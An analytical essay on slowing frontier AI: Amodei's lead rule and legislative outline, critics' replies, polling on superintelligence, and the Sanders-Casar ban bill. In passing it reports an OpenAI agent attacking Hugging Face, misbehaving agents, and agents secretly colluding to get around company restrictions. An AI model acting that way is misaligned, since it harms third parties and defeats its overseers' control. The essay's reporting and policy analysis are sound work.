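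The rule allows less time than Amodei wants. Suppose American companies are on course to reach some dangerous level of ability before Chinese companies, and nothing the Americans do would change when the Chinese reach it. The Americans can then delay by at most the length of their lead before the Chinese get there first. Raschka's comparison of public models puts that lead at about 93 days. Amodei hopes for a year or two, so his rule allows between an eighth and a quarter of the time he thinks would make a large difference.

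The limit is looser if Chinese developers depend on American advances. Suppose each day of American delay also holds the Chinese up by a fraction *f* of a day. The lead then shrinks by only 1 − *f* for each day of delay, and the total delay allowed is

*L* / (1 − *f*).

If *f* is one half, 93 days becomes about six months. *f* would have to be about three-quarters to get a full year. Nobody has measured *f*. *L* is also larger if the American companies' unreleased models are further ahead than their public ones.

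The rule also gives a country that is behind no reason to slow down, since it has no lead to give up. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Liu expects AI to do his job as well as he does within a year. But he wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models "would develop all the same", so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He was thinking of his career rather than national security, but Americans make the same argument about China. He also especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so an American lead is unlikely to reassure him.

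Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never defines a lead. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problems while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. One country might be better at cyberattacks and the other at robotics, and which country has the best model might change within a month. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect. Until someone defines the lead, nobody can work out how much slowing the rule permits.

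He is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing, because Amodei allows for both possibilities. Amodei's description of American companies as "carefully preventing" the risks of misaligned AI is odder, since he wrote the essay partly because one of those companies had failed to prevent them.

The best reply to Bauschard is to pick a measure and show that it matters. Parrack (2026) picks computing power in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The United States has about nine times as much of it for AI as China. Parrack considers this a lead of several years, compared with a few months in research. Slowing research doesn't shrink the lead in computing power, because the United States still has the chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of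 a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company that had let a Chinese one catch up could therefore pull ahead again.

The chips would also run more AI workers. If China has 1 unit of computing power, the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. If four American companies each matched China's research, they would use 2 units in total and leave 7, which is still 14 times what China has left.

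Parrack adds that rushing causes problems of its own. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. It might have progressed nearly as fast by working more steadily.

If Parrack is right, Amodei's rule allows far more than 93 days. But his argument depends on export controls continuing to work and on companies protecting their models from spies, since a stolen model would immediately erase a research lead. Kaplan's finding that training needs less computing power than outsiders had guessed also weakens the argument somewhat. The argument addresses only part of Bauschard's objection, because a country needs factories to use AI workers to build drones, and China has a great many factories.

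### The November outline for a law

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei followed up with an outline for federal legislation and revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run. Under his outline, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and every leading company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

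Amodei's most original proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He describes a range from using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to models building their own successors without human involvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. To draw a line between the two, he proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait.

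Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These figures are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. If it kept this up, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

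Anthropic also put off a training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's research continued in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

So the proposed wait would gain roughly as much time as the lead rule allows, and much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He wants the United States to pause that research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume the research as slowly as they could without losing.

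Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If a year or two is enough, a short American lead, tighter chip controls and Amodei's law might come close to providing that time. Lifland expects it to take many years. If he is right, no plausible lead is long enough, and safety depends on the agreement with China that Amodei lists as his third step.

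### Who would set the pace

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for supporting regulation. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Parts of the November outline do suit Anthropic. It already has embedded evaluators, so a law that forces competitors to admit them would add little to its own obligations.

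Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as an attempt to protect his company. A company seeking protection would probably ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability for harm. Amodei opposes both, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he writes that obeying the new rules should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. The waiting period would also be hardest on whichever company had the best model, since that company would gain most from using it to develop the next one.

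Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of manifestos by technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but says company leaders shouldn't decide the pace of AI development at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can punish banks. Without that threat, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, he says, many will apply for jobs at Anthropic. He points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

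*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) instead proposes making companies liable when their products hack websites, with fines large enough to threaten their survival. Companies would then slow down to protect themselves, and nobody would have to define a safe pace. This might work well for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it would work less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody could collect a fine if the catastrophe killed everyone.

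Karpf wrote in September, and the November outline addresses some of his objections. The law it proposes would require evaluators, allow the government to block models, and keep companies liable. But until Congress passes such a law, evaluators work at Anthropic only with the company's permission.

The two plans also differ in who would decide. Amodei's September plan left the main decisions to companies, which would agree among themselves while governments cleared legal obstacles and negotiated abroad. His November plan gave more of those decisions to Congress and a federal agency. This would indirectly give the public more influence than an agreement among chief executives, because voters elect Congress. The requirement to publish serious incidents would also help. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that decisions about the pace should go through democratic processes,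 and that these can't work if the public doesn't know what companies are training and how they control it.

Amodei also writes that society must have a say "in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. The public's say would cover how AI is used and, through Congress, how fast it is developed. He still rules out a halt, except that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and people who have already reached the same conclusion would have no part in it.

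## What polls and survey experiments show

Amodei wants society to have a say in how AI is used, and the Statement on Superintelligence would make strong public support a condition for building superintelligence. In polls, most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, even when pollsters mention delayed breakthroughs or competition with China. But few pollsters ask about superintelligence itself, and the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

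### Whether people want superintelligence

The most detailed poll on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute commissioned shortly before it published the Statement. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Few people have a settled view of superintelligence, so respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, but the description didn't mention China.

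Sixty-four per cent of respondents were against developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides this figure into the 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and the 34 per cent who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. So about half of the opponents wanted proof of safety, the same condition as in the Statement, and the other half wanted something stricter.

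Hardin reported Tegmark's figure of 95 per cent against a race. It presumably counts everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". But roughly another 11 per cent chose development through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of what companies do now. Bryson Gillette classed a further 16 per cent of answers as ambiguous. It would be fairer to say that four times as many people opposed the present course as supported it.

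Some of the poll's other figures come from questions that let people support several policies. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 per cent support slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent support an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. These total 137 per cent, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both, even though the two policies are incompatible. People who work in AI preferred heavy regulation to every other approach listed, yet 52 per cent of them also supported unrestricted development. Respondents often agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, so the question that made them choose one position is a better guide.

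People who knew more about AI were more likely to oppose developing superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72 per cent of those with high scores were against developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those with low scores. But the test included questions on whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who reads a lot about the dangers of AI would do well on those questions and would probably also be more worried. By contrast, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development.

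Other pollsters ask about the speed of AI in general, which probably makes most people think of chatbots and jobs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent thought so in February, while 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, questioned 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

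Between February and September, OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face and the heads of several leading companies called for a slower pace. Pew and AP-NORC polls from those two months had similar results, which suggests that these events persuaded few people who weren't already worried, though the polls asked slightly different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

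### Whether they expect the promised benefits

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans what type of impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. It asked 1,330 adults about seven of these areas in February and March 2026, and 1,320 adults about the other six in June and July. The table shows some of the results from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The remaining respondents expected the good and bad effects to be equal or weren't sure.

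| Area | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

Americans believe a good part of what the industry promises about medicine but very little of what it promises about prosperity. People who use AI often are more optimistic about medical research, though their experience with AI may not be the cause. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 72 per cent expected it to help medical research, compared with 31 per cent of people who hadn't used it at all.

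Expectations about AI's economic effects have worsened. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults, found less optimism than a year earlier about the economy, productivity and jobs, even though more people were using AI. This suggests that familiarity with AI is not enough to persuade people of the abundance claim.

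People also seem able to accept AI companies' promise of cures without trusting the companies. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Seventy-one per cent said scientific and medical advancements and 78 per cent said more power for the companies, so at least 49 per cent must have said both.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 66 per cent of respondents thought that creating abundance and eliminating scarcity was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent opposed developing it under current conditions, so at least 30 per cent held both views. These views are consistent, because someone can think that other considerations outweigh abundance, and 66 per cent also thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop it.

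Bryson Gillette asked the same people about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans at a wide range of tasks. Eighty-three per cent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop it. The closest reason offered for developing superhuman AI was "ending disease, aging, and death", which 58 per cent considered a good reason. Some of the gap probably comes from people who don't want to end death, but the result fits Aguirre's argument that most of the benefits people care about don't require superintelligence.

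The Axios Harris poll of May 2025 asked 2,123 adults (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025) to choose between speed and care in developing AI. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent preferred a slow approach that would "get it right the first time", even if it delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 per cent preferred quick development, even with mistakes along the way. The wording favours caution, because "get it right the first time" sounds like good workmanship and a delayed breakthrough sounds like a minor drawback. A question that mentioned patients dying while waiting for a cure would present the abundance claim more fairly and would probably get a closer result.

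Annenberg's figures also help to explain the votes against data centres. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July. Most respondents took part both times, so the increase wasn't just the result of asking different people. But over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

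### Whether they think anyone can stop it

Most Americans expect superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 67 per cent thought developers would build superhuman AI, 23 per cent thought something would prevent it, and the rest weren't sure. About half expected it within five years. Among people who scored high on the knowledge test, 77 per cent expected somebody to build it.

At least 31 per cent of respondents must have both expected superhuman AI and opposed its development under current conditions, so expecting the technology doesn't always lead people to accept it. A single poll can't show whether expecting it makes some people less willing to object.

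The question also tested a weaker claim than inevitability, because people predicted whether companies would build superintelligence, not whether anybody could stop them. Even the 23 per cent who thought something would prevent it included people who expected the technology to fail as well as people who expected the government to step in, so that figure does not measure confidence in political action.

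Distrust of the government could explain much of the pessimism. In May 2026, 67 per cent told CBS News that US government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that people use AI appropriately. In March, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac University that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Someone with these views might expect superintelligence because they think politicians will fail to act, but still believe that a better government could prevent it. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, think no government could prevent it in the long run.

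### Whether they would slow down if China might gain

The clearest evidence that people want both leadership and rules comes from Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while only 9 per cent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. At least 59 per cent must therefore have wanted both American leadership and rules that might slow development. The sponsor has an interest in finding strong support for American leadership, which makes the result for safety rules more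 convincing.

Many of the people who want America to lead in AI care about it only moderately. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI and another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important. The total of 77 per cent is close to Gallup's 79, so the two surveys probably agree. Among people over 65, 56 per cent called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

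Competition with China also ranked below several other aims in AP-NORC's September poll. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents could rate every aim as important, and competition with China might matter more to them if they thought safety would make America lose its lead.

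The polling firm Change Research presented that trade-off directly to 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were less keen, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities supported both stricter rules and keeping America's lead, much as in Gallup's results.

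A December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters looks even more one-sided. Eight in 10 favoured careful development to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China", according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). But the careful option mentioned only a benefit, and voters who chose it didn't have to accept that China might get ahead, as they did in Change Research's question. Some may have assumed that America could be careful and still win.

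America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, got a result more favourable to the industry. A plurality of its respondents agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the United States. The group advises readers that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions", though it adds that rapid development is still a minority position. It asked people to compare two dangers, whereas Change Research asked them to choose a policy. Someone could think Chinese leadership in AI is the greater danger and still want rules for American companies, especially if they think the rules would cause little delay.

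None of these questions states the strongest version of the China-race claim. Many voters may take losing "the lead" to mean worse software or a weaker stock market, while Aschenbrenner meant that China could gain a decisive military advantage and use it to dominate everyone else. If a pollster asked people to accept a high chance of that in exchange for slower development, support for slowing down would surely fall. A fair question would also have to mention the chance that nobody could control the superintelligence, whichever country built it. The results are still relevant to most of the disputes in which companies have used the China argument, because the state laws, audits and disclosure rules at issue would slow development only slightly.

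Many Americans also don't accept the usual account of who is ahead. Pew found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Annenberg found that only 5 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on US competition with China, while 43 per cent expected a negative one. The Annenberg result is hard to interpret because a "negative impact" on competition could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous.

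### Opinion outside the United States

There is some evidence from China, but only about students at elite universities, an unusual group. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* reports that 80 per cent of the students surveyed in 2024 expected AI to do more good than harm and 7.5 per cent disagreed. In the United States, Annenberg found that people who expected a negative impact from AI outnumbered those who expected a positive one by about two to one.

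Despite their optimism, most of the Chinese students supported regulation. In the account of the results on the AI Alignment Forum, also called *Survey*, 85.3 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. The Jamestown Foundation gives 31 per cent, which may count only those who agreed strongly, since both accounts put the share who disagreed at about 6 per cent. A further version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Survey*, adds that 60.7 per cent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. But the students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction.

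Students at elite universities may well become officials and engineers, but their views are weak evidence of what China's 1.4 billion people think, and even weaker evidence of what the Communist Party will do. People in China may also hesitate to tell a researcher that they disagree with the government, which already regulates AI.

In a larger poll, the British firm Public First (not the American political network of that name) asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries which country leads in AI, according to IT Question Answer's *Global Poll Finds China Overtaking the US as Perceived AI Superpower*. In 11 of the countries, including France, Canada and the United Kingdom, majorities named China. Americans were more likely to name their own country, the opposite of what Pew found. Half of Pew's respondents said that the two countries were equal or that they weren't sure, so the different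 answer choices in the two polls may explain some of the conflict.

### How much the wording matters

Letting people say they aren't sure can change a poll's results. In Pew's February poll, 16 per cent weren't sure whether AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 per cent, so apparently it either didn't offer that option or hardly anybody chose it. The share who thought the pace was about right was 19 per cent in Pew's poll and 27 per cent in AP-NORC's. Some of that 8-point difference may come from people who had no opinion and chose the middle answer.

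The results also depend on whether pollsters ask for an opinion about the present or a preference for the future. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes an older US survey in which 30 per cent thought the pace of AI development was fine, 2.5 per cent thought it too slow and 19 per cent were uncertain, which leaves just under half who thought it too fast. The same article cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger safeguards, in which 72 per cent preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. When the question gave more detail, 72 per cent still wanted to slow down, but 15 per cent wanted to speed up. The extra detail seems to have persuaded some undecided people to favour speeding up.

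To find out what a mention of China does, a pollster would have to give otherwise identical questions to two randomly chosen groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of 1,000 people support a pause, and that 52 per cent of another 1,000 support it when the question mentions China. The difference is 8 points. If both groups are simple random samples, its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043,

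or about 4.3 points. The mention of China therefore probably reduced support by somewhere between 4 and 12 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and because the groups were random, there is no need to worry that one had more Republicans or more pensioners.

Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the country. CBS News's published correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + *CV*²), where *CV* measures how much the weights vary. In the May poll, *CV* was about 0.8, which would raise the margin in the example from 4.3 to about 5.6 points. An 8-point effect would still be clear, but a 4-point effect could easily be chance. Bryson Gillette's stated margin of 2.2 points for the Future of Life Institute's poll matches the simple formula for 2,000 people, so the true margin is probably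 somewhat larger.

The 8 points are also a net figure. Twelve per cent of people might have turned against a pause when they read about China, while 4 per cent turned in favour of one because they feared an arms race. The example doesn't show that the public would reject a pause, since 52 per cent is still a majority, although the margin of error of 3 points means that true support could be below half. The example also measures the effect of one mention on people who heard no reply. In an election campaign, they would probably hear from both sides several times.

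Most comparisons between published polls don't meet even this standard. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents chose caution in an Axios Harris poll that mentioned breakthroughs, and about 80 per cent did in a Fox News poll that mentioned China. This difference doesn't show that China is the less persuasive argument, because the polls were seven months apart, one questioned adults and the other registered voters, and the questions differed in almost every word.

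### Experiments with messages

Researchers have tested messages about a race with China, but their results show little about how people view superintelligence. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey from before ChatGPT, includes an experiment on how to talk about an AI arms race. It concludes that communicating the danger requires explaining the trade-offs between policies. That fits the later polls, in which people supported both American leadership and strict rules until a question made them choose. GovAI also warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions between the countries, and recommended testing how accurate information about those abilities affects opinion.

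*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a more recent experiment, has a design that would work well for testing the industry's claims. Participants answered questions about AI, read a randomly assigned briefing packet, and answered the questions again. Four of the packets described either chatbots or recommendation systems, in language that did or didn't make them sound human. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society. Asking the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect, because each person's answers can be compared with their earlier ones. But people who have just answered a question may try to be consistent, or may guess what the researchers want.

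The abundance claim has been partly tested. Researchers randomly assigned Americans articles about either the benefits or the risks of AI, and the articles influenced readers' beliefs about its effects on society. But better health care is a smaller promise than an end to scarcity through superintelligence, and readers can believe the larger promise and still want to wait.

None of these experiments tested whether people still want to prevent superintelligence after being told it is inevitable. That would be the most useful experiment to run, because the polls show only that many people expect superintelligence and oppose it anyway. Researchers could give one group Amodei's argument from January 2026 that nobody can make authoritarian states stop, give a second group the same argument with a reply, and give a third nothing about the subject. They could then ask all three groups about a prohibition,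 both immediately and a month later. They would need to ask separately whether a prohibition is desirable and whether it is achievable. If they asked only whether the government should try to prohibit superintelligence, people who still want a prohibition but no longer think it worth demanding would look like supporters of superintelligence.

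## Whether the claims take the choice away from the public

Several critics of the AI industry believe that talk of inevitability is already taking away the public's say over superintelligence. No experiment has tested this directly, but there is evidence on three ways it could happen. People might stop asking for a prohibition because they think it is futile. Officials might never propose one. Or the forecast might attract so much money and talent that it comes true.

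### The critics' argument

O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema from December 2025, calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". His argument overlaps with those of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and of Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025), in *The Power of Inevitability*. Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

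1. AI companies and their allies tell the public that AGI or superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides.
2. Whether it comes, and when, actually depends on choices about funding, research and law.
3. People who believe the companies stop asking whether anyone should build it, and ask only how to prepare or who should be first.
4. The companies then settle the matter by default.
5. The decision belongs to the public, because everyone has to live with the result.

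Nieborg and his co-authors provide evidence for the first premise. They read 44 texts by or about OpenAI, including podcasts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails and patents, and found that its leaders present the company as both the creator of AGI and its gatekeeper. They quote a 2023 post in which Altman and two colleagues wrote that "stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime", that even this might not work, and that "we have to get it right". Nieborg and his co-authors conclude that inevitability is "less a statement of fact and more fundamentally an object of desire", since nobody can know every possible course of action. But people can rule out an outcome without knowing every option, as engineers do when they say that a bridge won't carry a train.

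The claims about abundance and the race with China can have a similar effect. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promised benefits are so large and vague that they seem to outweigh any harm. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres by arguing that people are bad at cooperating on climate change and AI has a better chance of solving it. O'Sullivan makes the same complaint about the race with China, in which "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness".

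The third premise is the weak one because it concerns what audiences do, and these critics mostly studied speakers, as Barkett did. The fifth is a moral claim that the companies could dispute, since inventors don't normally need the public's permission, though most inventions don't risk killing people who never accepted that risk.

The critics also doubted that anyone could build AGI soon. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then has made these doubts much harder to defend. The critics' argument about public choice is stronger without them, because the public would lose nothing by being unable to refuse superintelligence if it were impossible.

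### Accepting what seems certain

Psychologists have studied whether people come to like what they expect to happen. For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) gave a questionnaire to 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. It included a forecast supposedly from a group of experts with an excellent record. Depending on the version, the forecast ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

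Republicans and Democrats generally rated a candidate higher when his victory seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. People without a party showed no such pattern, and the trend in Democrats' ratings of Bush was weak enough to be chance. In a second experiment, 203 students read that their tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of changing. They minded a large increase less when it was more likely, and valued a large cut less when it was less likely. The probability of a small change made no difference.

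This seems to support the critics, but a later study found that people can also react in the opposite way. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain viewed the lower limits more favourably, while those told it was only likely viewed them less favourably. Both effects came from students who drove often.

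The researchers then told 258 Americans about a plan to ban phone use while driving. People who read that the ban would definitely apply to them said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still reject it said it mattered more, even when the chance of rejection was "quite small". Reading about a ban in India had neither effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Laurin explains that if a restriction is certain, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall". If people have a chance of defeating it, wanting the forbidden thing more gives them a reason to fight.

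The two studies suggest different public reactions to superintelligence. If it is like a tuition increase, people will mind it a little less each time it seems more likely. If it is like a speed limit, calling it almost certain will increase opposition, and only complete certainty will reduce it. In the second case, the heads of the AI companies undermined the inevitability claim in September 2026 by agreeing that they could slow down. But AP-NORC's poll later that month found no clear rise in concern about the pace of AI.

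Neither study closely matches the AI case. The 2012 experiments had only about 25 to 32 people in each group, and some of the differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants also read about decisions by governments and university trustees, who have the power to carry them out, while Altman can't pass a law. Laurin and colleagues add that people might never accept some restrictions, however certain, such as a law that let the state arrange all marriages, and the same could well be true of a machine that might kill everyone.

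Two later papers suggest where the effect might be strongest. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports field studies, including one on San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, which found that people view an expected change more favourably once it takes effect. Building superintelligence might therefore increase its popularity more than predicting it does, and polls taken afterwards would be a poor guide to whether people had wanted it. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. An advertisement about jobs and American innovation may therefore be more effective than an executive's announcement that nobody can stop AI, because the advertisement does not mention stopping it.

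These experiments all measured how people felt about an outcome or about the freedom they would lose. O'Sullivan also worries about "learned helplessness", in which people may still dislike superintelligence but see no point in objecting. Suppose someone would join a campaign only if it had at least a 5 per cent chance of success. Persuading them that the chance is 1 per cent would stop them from joining without changing their opinion of superintelligence. If enough people decided not to join, the lower estimate might become correct. The polls fit this account, since many Americans both expect and oppose superhuman AI, but they don't show whether those people have given up.

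### The bill to ban superintelligence

People who want to refuse superintelligence also need someone in office to propose refusing it. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands", and that American governments of both parties have acted as the industry's "chief enabler". Official plans often leave out the option of refusal. At the start of September 2026, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators for AI, according to the news site Forkast.

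The next day, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

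Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the two lawmakers' bill would require developers to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release. The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

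The definition is much broader than the bill's name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that matches people is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and some current models arguably do so already. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The announcement from Sanders's office supports this, describing OpenAI's agents secretly working together to get around the company's restrictions. Better drafting could fix much of this. The ban is also stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, because proof of safety and public support wouldn't end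 it unless Congress changed the law.

The Sanders-Casar bill has poor prospects. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Even if Democrats then had a majority, Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a milder one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would produce voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

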